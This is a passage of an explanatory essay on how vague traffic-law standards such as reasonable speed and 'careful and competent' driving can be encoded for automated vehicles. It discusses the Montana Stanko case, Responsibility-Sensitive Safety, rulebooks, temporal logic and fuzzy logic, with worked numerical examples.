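In principle, Article 5 also limits how slowly a driver may go. Prakken describes how Californian police stopped a self-driving Google car that was doing 24 mph (39 km/h) in a 35 mph (56 km/h) zone, with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car at 25 mph for safety. The police held that it was breaking a state rule that forbids driving slowly enough to impede normal traffic, except where safety requires the lower speed. Google and the police evidently disagreed about what safety required.

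Another Dutch rule comes close to giving a formula. Under Article 19 of the regulation, drivers must always be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. American lawyers call this the assured-clear-distance rule. If d is that distance, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration, the speed v must satisfy

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

so the highest lawful speed is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

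Suppose fog cuts the view to 40 metres on a rural road with a posted limit of 80 km/h, and the driver takes one second to react. If the car can brake at 5 m/s² on the wet surface, she may drive at up to about 56 km/h, the speed from which she can still stop within the distance she can see. On packed snow, with braking of 2 m/s², that speed falls to about 39 km/h. Driving at 80 km/h would break the law in either case, even though the sign allows it.

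Prakken thought that the automated vehicles of his day could follow this rule. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding what counts as "clear" is harder. On the school street, the lane may be empty for 100 metres, which would allow far more than 30 km/h, but a child could step out from behind a van 5 metres ahead. If the driver has to be able to stop for a child she cannot see, the formula allows only about 14 km/h past each van, even on dry asphalt. Few people would read the rule so strictly on an ordinary morning, though many would want something closer to that reading at 3:25 on a school day.

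Dutch liability law gives better guidance. The owner of a motor vehicle must pay for harm to a pedestrian or cyclist unless he proves force majeure, meaning roughly that he could not reasonably have been expected to prevent the accident. Courts almost never accept this defence when the victim is under 14. The child would have to have acted with recklessness bordering on intent, and carelessly running into the road does not qualify. These rules determine who pays after a crash, but Prakken also derives from them that drivers should expect other people's mistakes and take particular care near crossings, bus stops and obstacles. Local knowledge can matter too. In one case, the judges noted that cycling without lights after dark is not unusual in a big city such as Amsterdam.

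This emphasis on anticipation explains why the experienced driver slows down before the bell, but not how much she should slow down. It also supports the case against designing vehicles around crash dilemmas. Prakken reports that such dilemmas hardly ever occur in Dutch case law, which mostly deals with how much care a driver should have taken to avoid getting into one.

### The Montana speed case

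Many American states have a basic speed law, which requires drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even if the posted limit is higher. For many years, Montana had no other daytime speed limit for cars. People usually quoted its rule as "reasonable and prudent", but the words a court later struck down were "reasonable and proper". The statute required drivers to take into account the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the grade, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

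The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) describes a drive on a Sunday morning in March 1996. At about eight o'clock, a patrol officer followed Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph (137 km/h). The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow and without shoulders. It had occasional frost heaves, and hills and curves hid parts of the road ahead. The officer considered 85 mph unsafe but did not say what speed would have been safe. Two successive juries convicted Stanko.

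At the hearing, the judges asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been lawful there, and he could not give a number. When they asked about a new car on a clear day, on a dry interstate with light traffic, he answered that "it depends", partly on the judgement of the officer on duty. Montana had about 190 officers on the road and gave them no specific guidelines on when a speed became unlawful.

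The court held, by four votes to three, that this part of the statute was void for vagueness. The majority reasoned that a criminal law must tell ordinary people what it forbids, and must not leave police officers, judges and juries to decide basic policy case by case. They also objected that the statute listed factors without saying how to weigh them or which should take priority, an objection that an engineer who had to program the rule would share.

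The majority wrote that determining a reasonable speed on that road would require calculating sight and stopping distances, which they thought average drivers were not qualified to do. Automated vehicles can do this calculation many times a second. But it could not have settled Stanko's case from the court record, which established only that he could see at least 249 to 374 feet ahead (76 to 114 metres), the distance at which the officer had kept him in sight. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², the clear-distance formula gives a maximum of 59 mph for the shorter distance and 75 mph for the longer. Both are below 85 mph, but they assume he could see no farther than the minimum, and the opinion gives no measurements of how far he could see at the hills and curves.

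Chief Justice Turnage dissented because Montanans had apparently understood the rule for 43 years. This argument is weaker than it sounds because drivers had a numerical limit for about half that time. According to 930 KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, a national limit of 55 mph applied from 1974 until the mid-1990s. Justice Regnier's dissent, which Justice Gray joined, is more persuasive because a rule can have many borderline cases and still clearly cover the case at hand. Regnier cited the officer's testimony that at 85 mph Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill, on a road where farm vehicles might appear unexpectedly.

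The ruling barred only punishment for speed alone under a rule with no numerical limit, and it left the laws against reckless and careless driving in place. The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year. Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* keeps a vague standard below those limits, requiring drivers to slow to a "reasonable and prudent" speed for the conditions. As on the school street, Montana drivers now have a fixed maximum speed and must use their judgement below it.

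### Three designs for a law-abiding vehicle

Prakken compares three ways to make a vehicle conform to law of this kind. The first, regimentation, means designing the vehicle so that it cannot behave unlawfully, and verifying this before it goes on the road. Engineers compare the system's possible behaviour with a formal model of correct behaviour, and the vehicle does no legal reasoning. Prakken considers this approach of limited value for fully automated driving because nobody can predict every input a vehicle will meet on open roads. Developers also tested vehicles against "play books" of scenarios that the vehicles had to handle. Prakken repeats a warning by the legal scholars Leenes and Lucivero that a play book contains an implicit version of traffic law, which may be incomplete or too simple, and which is difficult to check until it is made explicit.

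In the second design, the vehicle uses rules in a formal language to reason about the law as it drives. Prakken regards exceptions and conflicts between rules as essentially solved, provided that the law already states the exception or ranks the conflicting rules. But in his view, such a system cannot recognise that a situation calls for a new exception or interpret a general clause such as "causing danger".

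Lawyers would turn to earlier cases for help with such a clause, but Prakken doubts that a vehicle could do the same. Existing programs for reasoning with cases mostly construct arguments for two opposing sides, while a vehicle needs one reliable answer. Statistical learning from court decisions would need many consistent cases and a stable set of relevant factors, and the Dutch decisions on traffic liability do not meet those requirements.

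The third design is training, in which the vehicle learns lawful behaviour from examples and practice without explicit legal rules. Developers then test the vehicle, since they cannot prove that its behaviour is correct. Prakken suggests that training might be realistic for modest machines, but that for very advanced ones it might amount to solving AI's long-standing problem of common sense. He does not say which group cars belong to. His pessimism about perception is now dated, since it rests partly on a 2014 report that Google's car registered pedestrians as moving columns of pixels and would not notice a police officer waving at traffic to stop. His legal argument has aged better. He argues that however well a vehicle learns, somebody needs an explicit statement of the law to check its behaviour against, and that this statement should be formal because the rules override one another.

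His own proposal, which can be combined with any of the three, is that government and industry, perhaps with insurers, would agree on concrete standards for the vague terms. A vehicle only needs a policy that complies with a term, not the term's full meaning. For example, Dutch drivers may not use main beam when following another vehicle "at a short distance". A system that dips its lights whenever there is a car within 200 metres ahead will satisfy almost any reading of that phrase, with little disadvantage.

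This works well when a vehicle can err on one side with little harm. Speed is harder because the law restricts driving both too fast and too slowly. A vehicle that passed every parked van at 14 km/h would satisfy the strictest reading of the clear-distance rule, but it would eventually impede traffic. The people who write the standard would have to choose a speed between these limits, a choice the law leaves to the driver.

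### The careful and competent driver

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

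The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put the draft statement of safety principles out for consultation on 17 June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under the draft, automated vehicles must be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard and others because they doubted that vehicles could meet it.

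The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out. Early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, collision risk varies between types of road, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are in use. These are good reasons, but the standard still has no measurable definition. The public's responses did not produce a clear definition of careful and competent driving either. People described behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and the department based its ten principles largely on these.

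Some of the principles are definite. The first requires vehicles to obey traffic law, including speed limits, so the draft rules out 40 km/h on the school street. The tenth says that any comparison with human drivers should use data that sufficiently represent unimpaired, undistracted drivers who follow the rules. Only two of the twenty cars in the speed survey described earlier kept to the limit, so the drivers of the other eighteen would not be a suitable benchmark.

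Other principles call for responding proactively to hazards, adapting to road conditions and showing consideration for children. All of these favour driving below 30 outside the school, but none specifies a speed. The draft does not rank or weight the ten principles, so it has the same gap that troubled the majority in Montana.

The gap is less unfair to a manufacturer than it was to Stanko, who could find out whether 85 mph was lawful only by being prosecuted. A manufacturer can discuss its vehicle's behaviour with the authorities before the vehicle carries anyone. The Montana majority also objected that vague rules leave public policy to officials. That objection is stronger for automated vehicles, because an authorisation can determine how a whole fleet drives past schools, whereas a patrol officer's opinion affects one driver.

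### The UN regulation

The United Nations has adopted nearly the same benchmark. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* adds that they do not cover driver assistance, which has separate UN rules. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object to the regulation. Unless more than a fifth do so, it will count as adopted and take effect at about the end of January 2027.

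The Department for Transport says the central requirement is that a system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation is more specific about how a manufacturer must support that claim, requiring a safety management system, an evaluation of the manufacturer's test methods, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the January draft of a companion regulation similarly relied on the safety case instead of a single performance figure.

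So the engineer has to propose and defend a meaning for "competent and careful". A British amendment from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would make this explicit in the official guidance. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking account of national differences. They could assess behaviours, as in the British draft, or compare the system with a reference driver, a model of how a competent person would respond.

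A reference driver model is more precise, but the precision can mislead because the result depends on the speed the model assumes. Suppose the modelled driver reacts in one second, brakes at 7 m/s², and is travelling at 30 km/h when a child steps out 12 metres ahead. The driver needs about 13 metres to stop and hits the child, so an automated vehicle that did the same would be no worse than the benchmark. At 22 km/h, the modelled driver would stop in less than 9 metres. The manufacturer has to decide, when it builds the model, whether a competent driver would already have slowed to 22 km/h because school was about to end.

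Even ordinary manoeuvres have needed clarification. Another British proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, explains that a requirement about interaction with other traffic still allows vehicles to join from a ramp or wait at an unprotected turn, even though other road users then have to adjust their speed. The guidance was still a draft in the spring, with further changes due before a meeting in September.

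National authorities may also interpret the benchmark differently. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver, for automated lane-keeping systems, as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The agreement behind the UN regulation provides for countries to recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's interpretation could affect how vehicles drive elsewhere. Great Britain would still have to authorise such a vehicle before it could drive itself on British roads.

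## How rule-based systems encode and rank driving rules

After an authority or manufacturer decides how a careful and competent driver would behave, the engineers of a rule-based system must write that behaviour as conditions a computer can test. They have several techniques for this and can use more than one in the same vehicle.

### States and thresholds

The simplest technique is a state machine, which is a list of driving modes ("states") with conditions for switching between them. A small one for the school street might have four states. In "cruise" the target speed is the posted limit of 30 km/h, and in "school" it is 20 km/h. In "follow" the vehicle keeps a gap behind the car ahead, and in "stop" it brakes to a standstill. The engineer writes the conditions for each switch, so the vehicle might go from "cruise" to "school" when it is within 100 metres of the school, the date is a school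 day, and the time is between 3:15 and 3:45. The software checks the current state's conditions many times a second and switches if one of them holds.

Anyone who reads the list can predict what the vehicle will do at 3:20, and a tester can try every switch. But the target speed drops from 30 to 20 at exactly 3:15, although nothing on the street has changed. Thresholds also cause problems when a measurement hovers around them. If the vehicle enters "follow" whenever the gap drops below 25 metres and leaves it whenever the gap exceeds 25, a half-metre sensor error can make it alternate between braking and accelerating. Engineers prevent this with two thresholds, say 25 metres to enter the state and 30 to leave it. They can also program the target speed to fall gradually over several minutes, but this hand-coded form of graded judgement covers only one case.

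Combinations of conditions are harder to handle than single conditions. Rain, a bus at its stop and a cyclist ahead may each need a response, and so may all three together. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) therefore proposes modelling each traffic rule separately. An engineer draws the rule as a behaviour diagram and converts the diagram into a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. Running the automata for several rules in parallel should then reveal conflicting rules.

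### Traffic rules in temporal logic

A state machine selects the vehicle's next action, while a formula in temporal logic specifies what must be true of a drive over time. A separate program, called a monitor, can check any drive against the formula, whether a person, a state machine or a learned planner did the driving.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote such formulas for German motorways. They first collected the relevant passages from the national traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and legal commentary. They restated each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it. Next they defined reusable building blocks, such as "in the same lane", and finally they combined these into formulas. Their rule on following distance, with the names slightly shortened,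 is:

G( same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) ) ⇒ safe_distance(ego, o) )

"Ego" is the automated vehicle and "o" is any other vehicle within sensor range. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if the left side holds, so must the right". G means "at every moment", O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the moment before". Under this rule, the automated vehicle must always be at a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last three seconds. The part with P identifies the start of a cut-in, when the other vehicle is cutting in but was not doing so a moment earlier.

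This is a defeasible rule with a built-in exception, which gives an automated vehicle three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in ahead. Without the exception, the automated vehicle would break the rule every time this happened.

The three seconds are one of about two dozen values that Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose. They count traffic as congested when at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are doing 10 km/h or less. A driver may pass a queue on its right at an "only slightly higher speed", which they set at less than 20 km/h faster. A car with no slow vehicle ahead impedes traffic if it is driving at least 54 km/h below the allowed or suggested speed. Where no limit is posted, they use 132 km/h as the suggested speed, so driving at 77 km/h is a violation but 79 is not. Each of these numbers replaces a phrase that a court would have interpreted case by case.

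They then ran the monitor on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, each visible for several seconds. About 37% obeyed every rule evaluated, 63% kept a safe distance throughout, and 78% kept to the speed rule. All complied with the bans on stopping, reversing and making U-turns, but no vehicle attempted any of these, so the results show only that the monitor raised no false alarms on these rules.

A result of 37% could mean that German drivers often break the law or that the formulas are stricter than the law, and the monitor's output does not show which. The formula for following distance, at least, is lenient, because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer. Even more drivers would have failed if it had assumed the full second that a person needs.

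A vague driving rule can be encoded as two tests instead of a single threshold. Working with a carmaker and a law firm, a project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) formalised 111 German rules relevant to motorway driving. It wrote each rule in two versions, one that detects only certain compliance and one that detects only certain violation. Prakken gives the example of the ban on using main beam "at a short distance" behind another vehicle. A driver using it at 250 metres is clearly complying and at 20 metres clearly is not, but at 90 metres neither version would detect compliance or violation. A person reviewing the drive can then see which cases are borderline. The vehicle can avoid them by dipping its lights early, as Prakken proposed.

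Coverage of traffic rules has grown slowly. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules in the literature. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later added rules for German intersections, with and without signals and signs, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Some researchers now use large language models to translate traffic rules into temporal logic, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites one such system. This may speed up drafting, but someone with legal knowledge would still have to justify each threshold.

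### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Specific traffic rules don't cover much of what drivers owe one another. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care, the general legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from the driving-technology company Mobileye and expresses five "common sense" rules mathematically. Drivers should not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly, or take right of way by force. They should also be careful where the view is limited and avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another.

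They wanted a mathematical model because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. By their figures, human driving causes about one death per million hours. They assume the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that rate, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and it would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

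RSS aims to guarantee that the vehicle will never cause a crash, as long as other road users behave within certain reasonable assumptions. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the vehicle will never be in a crash, which no model can do. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on every side, cannot avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it.

For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

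d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

where

- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car;
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

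The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, on the pessimistic assumption that it is still speeding up. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 14.9 metres during its response time and reaches 15.9 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 31.6 metres to stop. The front car stops in 12.1 metres, so the safe gap is 14.9 + 31.6 − 12.1, or about 34 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 21 metres and the safe gap to about 24 metres.

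RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap becomes too small. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. It starts when the gap is safe and moves to the next moment when it isn't. By the definition of d, the prescribed braking prevents contact until the gap is safe again, and the argument repeats from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a version of the proof for motion along the lane, checked with a theorem prover, and a way to carry the result over to working code.

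The proof does not help anyone choose the four parameters, and the required gap depends heavily on them. Maierhofer and colleagues use a simpler formula based on the same principle. In their formula, the following car does not accelerate during its 0.3-second reaction time and then brakes at 10 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s². The table shows the results of both formulas for two cars travelling at 50 km/h.

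| Assumptions | Required gap |
| --- | --- |
| RSS, b_min = 4 m/s² | 34 m |
| RSS, b_min = 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| RSS, b_min = 6 m/s², response time 0.3 s | 10 m |
| RSS, b_min = 4 m/s², front car can stop instantly | 46 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues' formula and values | 5 m |

All five gaps are "safe" under their own assumptions. At 46 metres, other drivers would keep moving into the space, and the automated vehicle would have to drop back each time. At 5 metres, passengers would be alarmed, and a slightly slippery patch would invalidate the calculation. A human driver who leaves more room because the road seems a bit slippery makes the same judgement about braking, but she makes it as she drives, whereas with RSS most of it is made in advance, when somebody sets the parameters.

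Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn that if b_max, the hardest braking the model allows, is too low, a real car may brake harder and the guarantee fails. If it is very high, the vehicle becomes too defensive to use in traffic. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads and for human and automated drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

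The need for a proof also restricts which driving habits RSS can include. RSS calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby car separately and applies the strictest one. Adding a courtesy rule to speed up slightly when a car approaches fast from behind would break this pairwise proof, because the rule would contradict the braking rule when a second car was braking ahead. The driver by the school who checks her mirror before slowing is weighing the car behind against the danger ahead. RSS leaves out this kind of weighing to keep its proof simple.

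### Rulebooks

A vehicle that must follow every traffic law will sometimes face conflicts between them, so its designers need to decide which rule takes priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method they used on the automated cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

In a rulebook, each rule gives a possible drive a score for how badly it would violate the rule, with zero for full compliance. A crude speed-limit rule would give 0 to a car that stayed below the limit and 1 to a car that did not. Censi and colleagues prefer a score that grows with the time spent over the limit and with the excess speed. With that score, a car that has to break the limit for a more important reason will do so briefly and by as little as possible.

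The designer then ranks the rules. The ranking can be partial, so two rules may tie or have no defined order. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. A gain on a lower-ranked rule therefore cannot make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one.

Leaving some pairs of rules unranked lets several parties contribute to the ranking. A country could fix the few priorities it cares about, and a city or a manufacturer could fill in the others. Censi and colleagues prove that ranking a previously unranked pair, merging tied rules, or adding a rule at the bottom never reverses a preference that the rulebook already implied. Adding a rule higher up could reverse one.

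### Overtaking a cyclist across a solid line

In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a planner had to get past a stationary vehicle. When they ranked clearance above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave room. When they swapped the two rules, it stayed in its lane and passed too close.

If the cyclist is moving, the car can also stay behind. Suppose the car is 2 metres wide and would normally travel at 40 km/h, in a lane 3.5 metres wide with a solid line in the middle of the road. The cyclist is travelling at 20 km/h, with the outer end of the handlebar 1 metre from the kerb. The rulebook specifies 1.5 metres of clearance.

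| Manoeuvre | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Speed lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 20 km/h |
| Pass within the lane | 1 m | 0 | 0 |
| Pass across the line | 0 | 1 m | 0 |

Avoiding a collision ranks above every other rule. If clearance comes next, then not crossing the line, then progress, the best choice is to stay behind the cyclist. Swapping the last two makes the car cross the line. If not crossing the line ranks first among the three, then progress, then clearance, the car squeezes past half a metre from the cyclist, which is the worst outcome for the person most at risk. A designer could rank clearance above the other two without ranking those against each other. That rules out squeezing past but leaves open whether the car waits or crosses the line.

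The collision rule ranks highest, but it is not simple to apply. To gain 25 metres on the cyclist, the car needs 4.5 seconds and covers 50 metres of road. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers more than 60 metres in that time. The automated vehicle therefore needs a clear view of at least 110 metres, so an empty opposite lane is not enough if the next bend is closer than that. Even with a long view, there is a small chance that a car will pull out of a driveway. Because no gain in progress can outweigh any loss on the top rule, a rulebook that counted every tiny risk would never allow the car to overtake, so someone must decide how small a risk to treat as zero.

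### Eighteen experts on the same manoeuvre

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked specialists about a nearly identical case to find out which reasons a vehicle should respond to if it is to be under meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct can be traced to a person who understands it.

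The researchers invited 35 experts, and 18 agreed to an online interview. Twelve were academics, six worked in industry, and nearly all were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Each watched a clip of an automated vehicle coming up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The vehicle was not allowed to cross the solid double yellow line. The opposite lane was empty, but no safe place to pass was in view, and the passenger had an important meeting. The interviewers asked what would happen next and why, and many experts also volunteered an opinion on what ought to happen. The researchers then sorted the reasons into 13 categories drawn from the experts' earlier answers about planning manoeuvres in general.

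Experts who expected the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist mostly gave two reasons, the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, and several thought the human would take control to do so. That answer assumes there is someone at the wheel who can drive, so it does not apply to a robotaxi.

Only one expert, the specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said outright that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake, arguing that staying behind frustrates passengers and disrupts traffic, which can itself increase risk. Some added that a car following closely would stress the cyclist. The experts therefore cited safety as a reason both to avoid crossing the line and to overtake.

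Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. If strictly obeying the law would defeat a legitimate aim such as comfort, efficiency or lower emissions, the vehicle may act pragmatically, but only if safety is fully maintained. The vehicle should obey the law by default and depart from it only within narrow limits, when obeying it would conflict with something more important.

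The study's list of reasons is useful, but its support for the guidelines is weaker. The opinions about what should happen were unprompted and came from a small sample, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts. The paper also counts one human-factors researcher among the supporters of overtaking but later describes them as a strict rule-follower. The "fully maintained" condition is demanding because the clip showed no safe place to pass, so the guidelines, taken literally, might require the vehicle to wait.

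Departures from a default are also awkward to write as a ranking. If the default is to obey the law, the rule against crossing the line ranks above making progress, but crossing the line to overtake a cyclist needs the opposite order. A designer could add a timer, so that avoiding delay has no weight for the first 30 seconds behind the cyclist and then outranks the rule about the line. The car would wait 30 seconds and then overtake if the road was clear, but someone would have to choose the length of the wait.

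Legislators sometimes make this kind of choice themselves. One of the British experts pointed out that UK law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h), even in a case like this one. An engineer can encode that exception in one line, but it doesn't apply to the cyclist in the worked example, who is travelling at 20 km/h.

### Objections and replies

The case for written rules is that other people can inspect them. If the car crosses the line, an investigator can look up the scores and see that clearance and progress outranked the rule against crossing. A regulator can object to a specific number before the vehicle goes on the road. Monitoring software can also check driving against the rules quickly enough for practical use. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules* (2019) found that a monitor for RSS rules ran efficiently even in heavy traffic.

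Critics of rule-based driving point to the thresholds, where a tiny difference in the facts produces a large difference in behaviour. Scores that grow with the size of the violation address part of this well, because they make the car depart from a rule by a little instead of abandoning it. But a clearance of 1.5 metres is still a threshold, and so is the level at which a risk counts as zero. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such values from data, so that the car adapts to local driving. They claim that this can never compromise safety, even with malicious data, because the safety rules still rank highest. That is true only of what those rules cover. If local drivers pass cyclists at 40 centimetres, a car that learns its clearance from them will do the same, and a rule against collisions will not prevent it, because passing that close without contact does not break the rule.

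Unlisted cases are a more serious problem. The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code, for Level 4 driving in a limited area, had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. That is an encouragingly small number, and a general rule such as "do not hit anything" also covers many objects that nobody listed. It does not cover the school bell, which is in no traffic code. A rulebook whose authors had not thought of closing time would show the car complying perfectly at 30 km/h, at 3:25 as at midnight. (Some researchers try to fill such gaps with fuzzy logic or commonsense reasoning.)

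A ranking can also have consequences that its designers might not want to defend in public. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car doing 34 km/h, too close for it to stop. One was coming the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the other was in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When collisions for which it would be at fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. One can defend the second outcome because the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong, but that defence is a moral position rather than an engineering result.

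Censi and colleagues agree that engineers should not settle such matters. They think priorities concerning safety and liability belong in national or global regulations, after an informed public debate, with human safety at the top and everything below it open for discussion. Aptiv adds that the rules have to be ranked, because a car that meets a double-parked truck beside a solid line must break a rule or stay where it is. Both replies are persuasive, but they depend on somebody supplying the ranking, and Britain's draft safety principles, as the previous section explained, do not include one.

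A rule-based system's written ranking may be wrong, but people can see it and argue about it. A learned system also trades a cyclist's comfort against a passenger's time, but it gets that trade-off from the behavior of recorded drivers, so nobody chose it deliberately or can read it off the model.

### Rules as a check on learned planners

Engineers can let a learned planner propose a vehicle's path and use written rules only to check it. RSS suits this checking role because its definitions do not depend on how the planner works.

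The arrangement resembles the simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering. A complicated controller with good performance normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the machine gets close to an unsafe condition. In a car, the learned planner might propose closing to 15 metres behind the vehicle ahead at 50 km/h. The checking layer computes the RSS gap of 24 metres, rejects the proposal, and limits the acceleration or applies the brakes. The planner can be opaque, provided that the checking layer is sound. Several works cited in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) treat RSS as a safety layer of this kind, and one of them extends it to allow for uncertain perception, which is important because a checking layer cannot keep a safe distance from a car that the sensors have missed.

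*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* cites 2025 work on using reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, to anticipate and avoid violations of traffic rules. This approach uses the formulas to train the planner as well as to check it afterwards. A manufacturer could also use its formulas to monitor millions of kilometres of recorded driving and include the results in the safety case that the new UN regulation requires.

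These studies show that the combination is workable, but not how widely vehicles on the road in 2025 and 2026 rely on it. Formal rules seem most likely to last where the danger is physical and measurable, as with following distance, red lights and the posted limit. A check on following distance would allow 30 km/h outside the school if there were no car ahead. A rule about limited visibility might rule out that speed, but only after somebody had decided how fast a child could run out from behind a van and how likely a child is to do so at 3:25.

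## Systems that infer the right behaviour from context

A rule-based system slows down outside the school only if an engineer wrote a rule for it. Other designs try to infer a suitable speed from the vehicle's surroundings, and they differ mainly in how they represent that context. Engineers have tried graded conditions and logic programs that encode everyday knowledge. More recently, they have trained models on recorded driving, and these models form their own representations. The school street is hard for all of these designs because at 3:20 the pavement is empty and the children are still indoors.

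### Graded rules

Fuzzy logic gives a condition a degree of truth between 0 and 1. An engineer might decide that "a pedestrian is near" is fully true at 5 metres and fully false at 30, and changes evenly in between. A pedestrian 15 metres away makes it true to degree 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for "the street is clear". Suppose one rule sets 15 km/h when a pedestrian is near and another sets 30 when the street is clear. A simple way to combine them is to weight each speed by the degree of truth of its condition:

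speed = (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 30) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 21 km/h

With the pedestrian 10 metres away, the result is 18 km/h. The speed changes smoothly with distance, whereas a state machine switches at a threshold. The degree of 0.6 measures how well "near" describes that distance. It is not a probability, since the system may know exactly where the pedestrian is.

An engineer could treat the school bell in the same way. If "school is about to end" rises from 0 at 3:00 to 1 at 3:30, its degree at 3:20 is about 0.67. With a target speed of 20 km/h when the condition fully holds and 30 km/h when it doesn't hold at all, the vehicle would pass the school at about 23 km/h. This removes the sudden drop at 3:15, but somebody still has to think of the bell and choose the numbers. Averaging is also less suitable for steering. If one rule is to pass an obstacle on the left and another is to pass it on the right,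 averaging them would send the vehicle straight into it.

Jiang, Worrall and Shan (2021), in *What is the appropriate speed for an autonomous vehicle?*, describe a controller that applies the lowest of three speeds: the legal limit, a speed based on how many pedestrians the camera sees, and a speed based on how close those pedestrians are to the vehicle's path. They took the controller's numbers from a human driver.

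For the second layer, the researchers used recordings of a person driving an electric vehicle around the University of Sydney's campus. Software counted the people in each image, and they calculated the driver's mean speed for each range of counts.

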